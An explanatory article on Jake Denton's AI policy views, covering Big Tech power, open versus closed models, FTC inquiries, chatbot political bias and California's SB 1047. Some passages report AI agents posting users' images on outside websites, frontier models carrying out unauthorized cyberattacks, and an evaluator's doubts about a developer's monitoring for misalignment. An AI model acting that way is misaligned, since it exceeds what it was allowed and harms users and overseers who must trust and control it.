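# Jake Denton on AI policy: Big Tech power, regulation and China

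## Jake Denton's career, published work and the terms of the debate

Jake Denton is an American writer on technology policy. He worked at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, and in February 2025 became chief technology officer of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law and shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department. He set out his views on artificial intelligence mainly in short commentaries and interviews from 2023 and 2024. He argued that the main danger is that a few large companies will control AI and keep its workings secret. He thought most AI safety rules would entrench those companies, and he wanted the United States to set international rules before China does.

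Denton said in a July 2023 Fox News interview that Congress should pass AI legislation, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *FTC hires Heritage Foundation policy alum as tech chief*. He objected to particular rules and to the firms he expected to profit from them, not to regulation itself.

### Career

Denton graduated from American University in 2021 and joined Heritage's Tech Policy Center. Heritage and Axios (2025) both give his title there as research associate. He announced his FTC appointment on X on 10 February 2025. He succeeded Stephanie Nguyen, who had taken the job in 2022 under Lina Khan, the chair during the Biden administration. The new chairman, Andrew Ferguson, had complained about the power of Big Tech while warning regulators against impeding American innovation. Denton also uses the term "Big Tech" for the largest technology companies, chiefly Google, Microsoft, Meta,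 Apple and Amazon.

Denton no longer runs the FTC's technology office. The last dated record of him in the post is from a panel on 4 June 2025. The FTC's *Organization Chart* (2025), dated 5 December 2025, lists Ian Mason as acting head of the office, and an undated FTC page gives his title as acting chief technology officer. Denton therefore appears to have left between June and December 2025. The exact date, the reason and his next job remain unclear.

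### From TikTok and censorship to AI

The Heritage Foundation's author page for Jake Denton opens with nine commentaries from September 2022 to April 2024 and a link to an outside project called *Safe Kids Online*.

| Date | Commentary | Reading time | Author |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 Sep 2022 | *Merger Filing Fee Modernization Act Is a Strong Step Toward Big Tech Accountability* | 5 min | Denton |
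| 14 Oct 2022 | *Biden Administration Outsourcing Online Censorship of Conservatives* | 3 min | Denton |
| 3 Nov 2022 | *Government Officials Need To Ban TikTok From Operating in the U.S.* | 3 min | Denton |
| 8 Nov 2022 | *Republican National Committee Targets Google Censorship in Lawsuit* | 4 min | Denton and Hans von Spakovsky |
| 8 Dec 2022 | *Apple May Soon Have To Choose Between China's WeChat, and Elon Musk's Twitter* | 5 min | Denton |
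| 12 Jul 2023 | *The Tech Trajectory* | 4 min | Uncertain |
| 11 Oct 2023 | *The U.S., Not China, Should Take the Lead on AI* | 4 min | Denton and Kara Frederick |
| 11 Mar 2024 | *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab* | 5 min | Denton |
| 19 Apr 2024 | *Tik, Tok: Time Is Running Out for Senate To Pass ByteDance Bill* | 5 min | Denton |

The five titles from 2022 cover mergers, alleged censorship of conservatives, and Chinese apps, and none mentions AI. The Daily Signal's *Jake Denton*, an author page on the news site that Heritage founded, lists two more pieces on similar subjects, one on President Biden's use of Big Tech and one on Chinese propaganda and spyware in children's video games.

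Denton took up AI in 2023, first in the July interview and then in the October article with Frederick, who directed Heritage's technology policy work. That article, which Fox News published, urged a larger American role in setting international AI standards. Denton's solo essay of March 2024 attacked the concentration of AI in a few firms, but a month later he returned to the subject of TikTok. He held firm views on corporate power and China before he wrote about AI, and he applied them to the new technology.

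Denton may have co-written *The Tech Trajectory*. Radio America calls it his report in *Breaking Down The Big Tech Policy Battle*, the program note for an interview with him. But Heritage prints his name beside each of his solo commentaries, and it prints no name beside *The Tech Trajectory* or the two commentaries he is known to have co-written.

By Heritage's estimates, the nine commentaries take 38 minutes to read in total, and the two with AI in their titles take nine minutes. A five-minute opinion piece has room for a position and an example or two, but rarely for a legal definition, a cost estimate or a reply to the best objection. Denton's silence on a question is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about it, and anyone who pieced together a full doctrine of AI governance from these articles would be partly inventing it.

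The views of Denton's employer and co-author can't stand in for his own where those are unknown. Heritage's Project 2025, a policy blueprint for a second Trump administration, questioned whether the FTC should continue to exist. Denton joined the FTC a few weeks after that administration began. His work for Heritage doesn't prove that he shared its doubt about the agency.

### The FTC post and the warning to Big Tech

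The FTC first hired a chief technologist during the Obama administration, to advise on new technology. The job grew under Khan. In 2023 the agency opened an Office of Technology under the chief technology officer, with its own staff and budget. The office employs security and software engineers, data scientists, AI specialists and people who study how design affects users. They help the agency's lawyers investigate companies, advise the commissioners on policy and keep in touch with outside experts. A technologist might, for instance, work out what an app does with the data it collects, so that lawyers can compare the result with the company's privacy policy.

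It is an influential job, but an advisory one. The commissioners vote on major actions, and the agency's bureaus run the cases.

That limits what Denton's arrival at the FTC alone could mean. In Axios' *Scoop*, a commission source said the agency's new hires had put Big Tech "on notice". Axios also quoted an essay in which Denton wrote that the companies had "abused the government's anemic enforcement of antitrust law to kill competition". The story was news because several technology leaders, Elon Musk above all, had backed Donald Trump, and the industry might have hoped for a gentler regulator. But the FTC was continuing its cases against Amazon and Meta and its investigation of Microsoft.

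Denton was one of four people in that story, and the others had more direct power over cases. Daniel Guarnera, the new head of the Bureau of Competition, had played a key role in the Justice Department's case accusing Google of monopolizing digital advertising. Lucas Croslow, the general counsel, had taken part in Virginia's legal actions against Big Tech. Chris Mufarrige, who led the Bureau of Consumer Protection, had called Big Tech "the issue of our generation". Denton's essay was good evidence of the views the new leadership wanted around it, but it didn't reliably indicate what the agency would do.

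### Denton on children and the attention economy

The fullest record of Denton speaking while in office is the FTC's *The Attention Economy* (2025), the transcript of a workshop on children and technology. He sat on a panel about how the agency could protect children online. The agenda, the FTC's *The Attention Economy Workshop* (2025), lists him with Meg Leta Jones of Georgetown University and Wes Hodges of Heritage. Denton began by saying that his views were his own and not necessarily the commission's.

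Denton argued that a platform earns more when its advertisements match the user, which requires data on how the user behaves. More time on the platform yields more data, so designers add features that keep people there: push notifications, likes, follower counts, endless feeds, and "stories" that vanish after 24 hours so that users must check every day. Denton blamed this business model for lost sleep, attention problems and behavioral disorders in children, whom he called "the collateral damage" in a war for attention. He thought that users aged 13 to 18 might be the most lucrative group, and federal privacy rules for children cover only those under 13.

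The early steps of this argument are easy to accept, since a company that sells advertising gains from holding its audience. The last step, from app design to behavioral disorders, is a medical claim that needs evidence, and Denton cited no research for it. He relied instead on his own adolescence as one of the first users of Instagram. He also faced little challenge at the event. Lawyers from Perkins Coie noted in an account on Mondaq that a disinvited speaker had criticized the event for including nobody from the technology industry.

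Denton was blunter about AI chatbots. He said Meta had built them into its platforms so that users could hardly scroll without being invited to talk to a fictional character or an imitation celebrity. App stores offered others clearly aimed at children, and these could turn sexual within "five to six messages". He added that parents usually had no way to follow the conversations, that nobody knew where the data went, and that many of the apps came from "one-off small shops" without the standards of a large company. This last complaint complicates his essays, which treat the biggest firms as the main threat, because a small developer can pose a greater risk to a child talking to an unsupervised chatbot.

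His remedies were mostly modest:

- The FTC should hold platforms to the promises in their terms of service.
- Lawmakers should stop postponing and pass some basic protections, even though the technology keeps changing.
- Young people should be able to delete their data when they become adults. To the objection that this is technically impossible, Denton replied that Europe had "basically figured this out".
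- Parents should make their children's accounts private and remove old photographs, because "nudify" apps turn ordinary pictures into fake nudes.

He also described what the agency would need to enforce the Take It Down Act, a May 2025 law that makes it a crime to share intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent. The FTC enforces the law's requirement that platforms remove such an image within 48 hours of a victim's request. Denton expected a "staggering" volume, and wanted specially recruited staff who could cope with looking at the images, and separate servers to keep the images away from the agency's other files.

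None of this concerned open-source AI or the licensing of powerful models. The panel adds to his record on consumer harm but does not change his earlier arguments about who should control AI.

### The FTC's inquiries into AI companies

Three months after the workshop, in September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test and monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The agency also asked how they make money from users' engagement, approve the characters their chatbots play, enforce age limits and use the contents of conversations. It issued the orders under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it demand information for a general study without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

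The documents suggest that others at the FTC, rather than Denton, were behind the orders, although he had raised the same worries in June. Commissioner Melissa Holyoak called for a 6(b) study of companion chatbots at the workshop, according to the Perkins Coie lawyers. The commissioners voted 3-0 to approve the orders, and the FTC named two members of its Bureau of Consumer Protection as the lead staff. Its announcement does not mention Denton.

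A year later, on 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed that the agency was investigating leading AI companies and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, Capelouto and Gold (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR*. The agency had opened the investigation that summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation relies on the ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. Deutscher (2026) added in *FTC reportedly investigating OpenAI, Anthropic over potential consumer risks* that it would probably cover harm to consumers from rogue AI agents, programs that take actions their developers did not intend. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that such agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites at least 53 times.

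On 14 October the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena used to gather evidence for a possible lawsuit. Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that each was more than 50 pages long and that the agency asked for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. A person familiar with the investigation told Curi that the FTC also planned to make top executives testify and to send demands to outside AI organizations. By then Ferguson also co-chaired President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which had just ordered AI companies to report safety incidents immediately.

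Denton had left the technology office at least nine months earlier, and none of these reports credits him with a role. The targets also don't closely match his earlier ones. OpenAI and Anthropic are not among the five companies central to his idea of Big Tech, although Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic.

### Open and closed models, capture and preemption

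Denton's essays on AI rely on a distinction between open and closed models. A language model consists largely of a huge file of numbers, called *weights*, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model, while people without the file have to ask someone who has it.

The developer of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and lets users reach the model only through an app or a paid connection. The developer can therefore watch for misuse, block customers, and change the model's behavior or withdraw it at any time. The developer of an *open model* publishes the weights for download. Users can then run the model on their own machines, retrain it and remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot take back the copies they have downloaded.

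Denton called such models "open-source AI". The phrase comes from software, where it means that anyone may read and change a program's source code. AI models described this way are often less open, because many developers publish the weights but withhold the training data and code. Outsiders can modify these models but cannot rebuild them or check what data they were trained on.

*Regulatory capture* means that companies shape the rules that govern them, to their own advantage. Suppose a license costs every AI developer $5 million a year. A company with billions in revenue will barely notice, while a start-up with $10 million in the bank loses half of it. The large company may then welcome the rule because it helps keep out rivals. To show capture, a critic needs evidence that companies influenced the rule and that it serves them better than it serves the public. The unequal burden is not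 enough, because well-intended safety rules can also be hardest on small firms, and a company may support a rule because it believes the danger is real.

*Federal preemption* is the displacement of state law by federal law. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also set minimum standards that states may exceed, set limits they may not exceed, or bar them from regulating a subject at all. Denton worried about small developers, and preemption could both help and hurt them. Fifty different sets of state rules are hardest on companies that cannot afford the legal work of complying with them all. A single national rule spares them that expense, but it also means the largest companies need to win over only Congress.

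## Big Tech power, political bias and the case for open-source AI

Denton made his fullest case against closed models in *Big Tech's A.I. Power Grab*, an essay in the online magazine Compact in March 2024. Elon Musk had just sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for abandoning its founding mission. Denton thought the suit raised a larger question: would many people develop AI in the open, or would a few companies develop it in secret? He argued in five steps:

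1. OpenAI turned from openness to profit. It set out to share its work with researchers everywhere, but it restructured in 2019 to make money. Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 then made it a "corporate juggernaut" worth more than $80 billion.
2. Closed models hide their data and decisions. When a chatbot gives a slanted answer, outsiders cannot find the cause or check the repair.
3. Businesses that adopt these models import the developer's values. The model determines what it will and won't write, so each customer takes on choices made at Google or Microsoft. Denton compared this to letting in a Trojan horse.
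4. Control gathers in a few firms as adoption spreads. Denton cited a McKinsey survey in which a third of organizations already used generative AI, and a Conference Board survey in which 56 percent of workers used it on the job.
5. Open development is the remedy. Denton credited shared code with the success of Linux, Firefox and Android, and asked lawmakers, business leaders and citizens to support the same approach in AI.

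He concluded that unaccountable companies, rather than a superintelligent machine, were the real existential threat.

The claim about businesses is the most important to Denton's argument and has the least evidence. A company that writes its marketing with GPT inherits some of OpenAI's choices about tone and forbidden subjects, but it can edit the text, try a rival model or cancel the contract. Denton named no business whose values a model had changed, and the surveys he cited measured use rather than dependence. He also wrote that such influence was "virtually impossible to detect", yet by his own account users spotted the slant in Google's Gemini soon after its release.

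His examples of openness weaken the contrast he draws between open source and Big Tech. Google leads the development of Android and gives away the code, yet it still dominates phone software alongside Apple. Three months later, in *California's Gift to Big Tech* (2024), Denton praised the open LLaMA models, which come from Meta. A large company publishes a model's weights when that suits its business, and it can keep the next model closed.

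### Microsoft, OpenAI and the concentration of power

In the June essay, Denton wrote that the partnership with Microsoft had turned OpenAI into "what is effectively a subsidiary". In law, a subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually by owning most of its voting shares. Bass and Nylen (2023), in *Microsoft says it's not an OpenAI shareholder*, reported that Microsoft denied owning any shares in OpenAI. Regulators were examining Microsoft's $13 billion investment at the time.

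Denton's word "effectively" points to dependence rather than ownership, and he had a better case for dependence. He quoted Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, as saying that even "if OpenAI disappeared tomorrow" Microsoft would have "all the IP rights and all the capability". A company that holds rights to its partner's technology and supplies the partner's computing power is in a strong position in any dispute between them. Denton was wrong to claim that the remark also revealed the true motive for keeping models closed.

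The partnership has since loosened. OpenAI restructured its for-profit business in October 2025 and gave Microsoft a stake of roughly 27 percent, which OpenAI valued at about $135 billion. In April 2026 Microsoft gave up much of its exclusivity. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) published, OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider, although it will normally launch them first on Microsoft's. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a fixed total.

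Before the change, Microsoft had reportedly considered suing OpenAI and Amazon over a $50 billion cloud deal (Quartz, 2026), a step a parent company rarely needs to take against its own subsidiary. Microsoft does not control OpenAI in the way Denton's label implies, because it holds only a minority stake and OpenAI is free to sell through Microsoft's rivals.

His wider worry is better supported. OpenAI became independent of Microsoft partly by turning to Amazon, which agreed in February 2026 to invest up to $50 billion. Anthropic has similar backing from Amazon and Google. Companies outside Denton's Big Tech five now build leading models, but they depend on Big Tech's money and data centers.

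Cheaper and more open models give small companies another way to enter the AI market. Denton noted that LLaMA often rivaled closed models at a fraction of the computing cost, and a start-up can adapt such a model without paying to train one from scratch. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that two conservative social media companies, Gab and Truth Social, had their own chatbots by late 2025. Truth Social's, however, relies on Perplexity, another company's AI search engine. Falling costs give more companies access to existing AI capabilities but do less to help them build the next frontier model, where the biggest spenders still have the advantage.

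Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. He withdrew the original suit in June 2024 and filed a similar one in federal court that August. In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, an Oakland jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it did not rule on the merits, Fortune (2026) reported. The unanimous verdict was only advisory, but the judge accepted it and dismissed the claims, according to DW. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that Musk complained of a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal. Musk also had a commercial interest in the case, since his company xAI competes with OpenAI.

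### Gemini and measurements of political bias

Denton's main example of hidden bias was Google's chatbot Gemini, which in early 2024 generated historically inaccurate images of Nazis, America's Founding Fathers and 19th-century senators. Denton wrote that Gemini had an "aggressively woke bias" and could not produce images of white people. He also wrote that it had generated text defending pedophilia and arguing that Musk was worse than Hitler. Brookings confirms the inaccurate images but does not mention the other two incidents. It suggests that Google may have overcorrected for racial bias in training.

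That explanation partly supports Denton, because Google had made a choice about values that users discovered only when it went wrong. But the result looks more like a mistake than a plan, and one mistake can't show which way chatbots lean in general.

Brookings tested that more systematically in late 2025, giving seven chatbots two political quizzes. The Political Compass Test has 62 questions and scores economic and social views separately. The Pew Research Center's 16-question quiz places people on a scale from left to right. The researchers put each question in a new chat, generated three responses and used the most common answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it again, up to five times, to choose an option.

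| Chatbot | Company | Result in the Brookings tests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI | Leaned left |
| Llama | Meta | Leaned left |
| Claude | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 leaned left and always added context; the newer Sonnet 4.5 often refused to answer |
| Gemini | Google | Consistently refused to answer |
| Grok | xAI | Moved right on the Political Compass since earlier tests, but came out as an "establishment liberal" on Pew's quiz |
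| Arya | Gab | The most conservative of all on the Political Compass, and at the far right of Pew's scale |
| Truth Search | Truth Social | Leaned left on both quizzes, although it cited conservative news sources |

Arya leaned conservative, but it gave inconsistent answers to 42.5 percent of the questions and sometimes garbled the words. When rating the two parties out of 100 for Pew's quiz, Arya gave Democrats 20 and Republicans 70, while nearly all the others gave both 50 or declined.

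Quizzes like these are a crude measure of political bias. Few people ask a chatbot to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", and a model that picks an option after being pressed repeatedly may behave differently in a long conversation. Grok's split result shows how much the choice of quiz matters. Developers have since replaced most of these models.

The Washington Post instead examined whether popular chatbots gave balanced responses to controversial political questions. According to *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026), ChatGPT most often presented left-leaning arguments, while Gemini offered arguments from both sides. Hindi's summary doesn't include scores or the number of questions, so it doesn't show how strong the lean was. The Gemini result fits the Brookings finding, because a chatbot that avoids taking sides would refuse a quiz and give both sides of an argument.

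Denton was right that popular chatbots tend to lean left, but the tests give less support to his view that secrecy is to blame. Llama leaned left too, even though Meta publishes its weights. Brookings attributes the lean partly to training text from sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia, which both open and closed developers can use. It also cites Stanford researchers who argue that perfect neutrality is impossible because even a moderate position is political.

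The clearest case of what Denton feared came from Musk, whose lawsuit had prompted Denton's essay. In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, and it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk, Grok's owner, apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day he released a version that changed the answer for every user to "sub-replacement fertility rates", meaning too few births to keep the population steady.

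### The FTC's proposal on "suppression of accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed its own response to slanted chatbots, a policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI. The agency reasoned that companies market their chatbots as effective and suitable for people's tasks, which leads customers to expect accurate and objective answers. A company that secretly steers those answers toward an ideological goal may therefore be deceiving its customers, which the FTC Act forbids. The company could avoid liability by clearly disclosing the steering.

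President Trump had asked for such a statement in an executive order of 11 December 2025 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2026). The order also told the agency to address state laws that require developers to alter accurate outputs. The FTC singled out Colorado's AI law, which it said coerces companies into advancing the state's ideology. It argued that federal law would override the Colorado law where the two conflict.

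Critics replied that the plan would make the government the judge of truth. Noble and Tsukayama (2026) made this argument for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*. Keith Fentonmiller argued in Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) that the FTC had identified no false advertisement and no deceived consumer. He considered steering a chatbot a form of editing, which the First Amendment protects. In 2004 the FTC had refused to challenge Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" because the FTC's chairman at the time said that judging news content was up to the American people.

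Fentonmiller also doubted that disclosure would work. Truthly, an openly Catholic chatbot, comes with a disclosure of its bias but also a promise to give users the truth. The FTC might find that the promise cancels the disclosure, and the maker of a religious chatbot could then face charges over its religious answers.

The FTC would have a stronger case if it compared a company's promises with its internal instructions. If a company advertised neutrality while ordering its engineers to favor one party, the agency could prove deception without deciding which party was right. The critics' objection would apply once the agency had to rule on the correct answer to a disputed political question. An evenhanded policy would have to cover changes like those Musk made to Grok as well as errors like Gemini's.

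The FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) was still a proposal with no effective date at the end of August 2026, a month after the comment period closed. There is no sign that the agency has since adopted a final version. Even a final version would have limited legal force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of agency guidance, according to the law firm BCLP (2026).

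Nothing indicates that Denton wrote the proposal. By the time Trump issued his order, someone else was running Denton's old office. Denton had also shared some of the critics' distrust of government. In *The U.S. Shouldn't Go the Way of Europe on AI* (2024), he accused the American and British AI safety institutes of trying to "exert control over what AI systems can say and do".

### Explainability

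Denton had suggested a different legal remedy in a podcast interview with The Daily Signal in November 2023. He asked Congress for "explainability legislation", which would let auditors examine how a model reached its decisions. He was most concerned about critical systems, where a mistake could cause real-world harm. He said even the engineers at most AI companies couldn't tell why a model had given a particular answer. He wanted auditors to trace an answer back to the data behind it, which might be a fake news story or a discredited study.

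This is closer to an unsolved research problem than to the "Computer Science 101 type stuff" Denton called it. Training blends the effects of a vast number of passages into the model's weights, the numbers it uses to calculate an answer. The weights contain no record of which passages influenced that answer.

Published weights let outside researchers record a model's internal activity, alter that activity and see how the answer changes, or retrain the model and compare the results. Someone who uses the model through an app usually sees only its answers. But the weights are billions of unlabeled numbers, and having them doesn't explain why the model answered as it did.

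Interpretability researchers try to supply that explanation. As of 2026, they can match some patterns of internal activity to recognizable concepts, strengthen or suppress those patterns to change the output, and trace some of the steps behind a short answer. The resulting explanations fall well short of the complete audit that Denton described. Tracing an answer to its sources also requires the training data, which many open developers withhold. Closed developers can do interpretability research on their own models, so the advantage of open weights is that outsiders can do it without permission.

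If Congress required a full explanation of every answer, no developer of a large language model could comply, and the law would hurt the small developers Denton wanted to protect as well as the large companies. A narrower law might require developers to document their data and tests, or keep unexplained models out of critical systems such as power grids. Denton did not say which he wanted. In May 2024 he wrote that governments could reasonably demand more transparency from some private companies' models, but should not put open-source projects under the same scrutiny. That exemption is hard to reconcile with his concern for critical systems, because an open model that runs a power grid can be just as hard to explain as a closed one.

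### The safety of open weights

The main objection to open release is that it cannot be undone. If a developer discovers a dangerous use of its open model, it cannot recall the copies or keep the safeguards in place, so one release can give criminals a lasting tool.

Denton replied in the May 2024 essay that openness makes models safer. Closed systems "claim to be safer but remain unaccountable", he wrote, while experts around the world can test and improve open ones. This is a good answer when the danger is an accidental flaw. Outsiders may catch mistakes that a company's staff missed or preferred not to publicize, and the public doesn't have to take the company's word that its model is safe.

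Openness is a weaker answer to deliberate misuse. When researchers find a hole in ordinary software, the developer issues a fix, and users have good reason to install it. But a criminal who has stripped the safeguards from a model has no reason to switch to a safer version. A business can retrain an open model to remove its developer's politics, but a fraudster can also retrain it to remove its refusal to write scams, and developers have no reliable way to allow one and prevent the other.

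As an example of the benefits of openness, Denton praised the applications that developers had built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, including a patent-claim generator and the game AI Dungeon. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages during 2019 because it worried about misuse, but it reported no strong evidence of misuse when it published the largest version that November. That outcome supports Denton's case, but GPT-2 often became incoherent within a few paragraphs. A model that can carry out long tasks by itself gives a malicious user far more help, so GPT-2's record is poor evidence about the risks of releasing frontier models openly.

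A developer could instead let outside researchers examine a closed model's weights under supervision. This would provide some of the scrutiny Denton wanted without an irreversible release, but the company would still decide which researchers got access.

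## Frontier risk, Biden's AI order, and state and federal regulation

*Existential risk* usually means the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future prospects. In his March 2024 Compact essay, Denton called the danger from a "sentient superintelligence" speculative and reserved the word "existential" for technology companies that answer to nobody. He didn't explain why such a machine was unlikely or how a company could threaten humanity's survival. The passage makes most sense as a complaint that talk of future machines distracts lawmakers from present monopolies.

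A program does not need sentience, the capacity to feel, to break into a hospital's network or help someone make a weapon. President Biden's 2023 AI order, which Denton had criticized four months earlier, described the most worrying models by what they could do. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gives three examples: making it much easier for non-experts to obtain weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

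Evidence of both misuse and loss of control has grown since Denton wrote. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The centre said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have also carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorized, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (2026).

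In October 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause one, rather than because of their training or safeguards. It called Anthropic's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

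The same review supports Denton's complaint about secrecy. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, METR suspected that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. Outsiders will struggle to spot a dangerous model if only its developer can see how it behaves. Corporate power and dangerous machines can each make the other worse, though Denton treated them as rival explanations of the threat.

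He also distrusted the phrase "AI safety". In a May 2024 essay that the Heritage Foundation republished, he called government safety programs a "smokescreen for more control" over what AI may say. The phrase does cover very different things. Developers use similar training to make a model refuse to write a racist joke and to make it refuse to give a recipe for nerve gas. But Denton offered no example of the American or British safety institute trying to suppress an opinion. Governments have since shown that they can separate security from speech. In February 2025 Britain renamed its body the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or free speech. The United States renamed its own institute that June, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, like Denton, complained of censorship in the name of national security. Both bodies kept testing models for security risks.

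Denton has no known statement on *effective altruism*, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. It often comes up in this debate because some of its donors fund work on AI risk. In June 2024 Denton attacked "lavishly funded nonprofits" as proxies for the technology industry, but he named no group or donor, so the remark isn't evidence of his opinion of the movement.

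### Biden's executive order

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, and Denton discussed it that week with The Daily Signal. He called the framework in the White House's summary "strong" but objected to the full text, which he said pushed diversity goals into provisions on other subjects, including national security.

His example was *red teaming*, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm. Denton said the order's definition sent security testers looking for outputs that "might hurt someone's feelings". He had a basis for the complaint, since "harmful or discriminatory outputs" are the first example in the definition, but he was wrong to suggest that the order had turned security testing into a search for offensive remarks. The definition also lists unforeseen behavior, limitations and the risk of misuse, and it doesn't tell testers to prioritize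 any of these examples. The order's reporting rules for the most powerful models were narrower. Until the government issued testing guidance, companies had to report the results of any red-team tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence over real or virtual events, and self-replication.

He also objected that the order did not define words such as "equity" and "harm", which would let officials apply them to anything they liked. Neither word is among the 33 terms the order defines, although it cites an earlier Biden order that does define equity. Vague wording matters less in an order that mostly tells agencies to write guidance than in a law that punishes companies, but it could still have caused trouble once agencies turned the guidance into requirements.

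Denton's practical objections were stronger. The order divided the work among agencies that had few AI experts, and he doubted that engineers earning seven figures would leave Silicon Valley for a government salary. Companies also kept much control over what they disclosed, so officials would struggle to tell what was missing. The White House said in July 2024 that agencies had hired more than 200 AI specialists, a small number for the whole federal government. Denton's own proposal, a law requiring explainable models, would have needed even more expert auditors.

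President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, so nobody learned how well the federal government could have enforced it over the long run.

### California's SB 1047

Denton examined SB 1047, a bill by the California state senator Scott Wiener, in more detail than any other AI rule. It would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans, test for catastrophic abilities and be able to shut down the models they controlled. Catastrophes included mass-casualty attacks and cyberattacks that did at least $500 million in damage. In a June 2024 essay, also on the Heritage Foundation site, Denton argued that the bill would "help powerful firms stifle competition".

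SB 1047 relied on a *compute threshold*, a legal trigger based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Denton gave the threshold as 10^26 "Floating Point Operations Per Second" and named GPT-4 as one of the few systems at that level. The unit is wrong, because the bill counted total operations in training, while operations per second measure a computer's speed. GPT-4 was probably also below the threshold. OpenAI has not published its total, but the research group Epoch AI estimates it at about 2 × 10^25, a fifth of the threshold.

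By the time Denton wrote, legislators had removed a clause covering smaller models with similar performance and added a second condition, that training had to cost more than $100 million. Denton thought the reporting rules would still burden "developers with meager resources", but a company that spends $100 million to train one model is not poor. Wiener argued that start-ups would stay "free to innovate", while the largest developers would have to carry out safety tests they had already publicly promised. The bill also planned a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and start-ups.

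Denton could have made a better case by tracing the bill's effects on open models. A start-up that builds on Meta's Llama depends on Meta to keep publishing the weights. If Meta feared a lawsuit over what other people did with modified copies, it might stop publishing them, and the start-up would suffer even though the bill didn't apply to it.

Instead he focused on the proposed Frontier Model Division, a state office that would have issued guidance and received developers' compliance certificates. Denton called it a "bureaucratic Leviathan" with power over companies of any size. But the duties applied only to developers with a covered model, so a small company without one had nothing to certify. Legislators cut the division from the bill in August 2024. They also limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and asked developers to take "reasonable care" instead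 of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. A company that modified someone else's covered model would take on the developer's duties only if it spent more than $10 million on the work.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their cost and size rather than whether they were used for critical decisions or in risky settings. He wrote that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

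Denton had made a similar argument in June. He denied that a model's size makes it dangerous, and wanted rules on how people use AI, aimed at specific harms such as privacy violations. Such rules work well when the user is easy to identify and has something to lose, like a bank that screens loan applicants. They do less to stop a criminal who uses a model to write malware, because the criminal is already breaking the law and often only the developer can make the model refuse.

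### Who wanted the rules?

Denton titled the essay *California's Gift to Big Tech*, but Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill. Anthropic, which had asked for several of the August changes, said the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk supported it. Denton wrote before most of these companies had taken a public position. The opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI is still strong evidence against his claim, because companies rarely fight a law they expect to protect them from competitors.

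In the debate over licensing, Denton had better evidence of regulatory capture. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate in May 2023 to create an agency that would license powerful models, and Microsoft also supported licensing. A license can keep out competitors in a way that a published safety plan does not. Denton also wrote that AI lobbying had surged 185 percent in 2023, driven largely by "a handful of tech giants". That figure matches a count by OpenSecrets, which tracks lobbying, but it measures the number of organizations involved, which rose from 158 to more than 450. The increase suggests a much wider range of interests than Denton described.

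Newsom signed SB 53, a more modest bill from Wiener, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. Large developers must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. The law drops SB 1047's requirements for shutdown controls and outside audits. The same pattern appears in other states. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, found that the most demanding state bills had failed by June 2026, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law.

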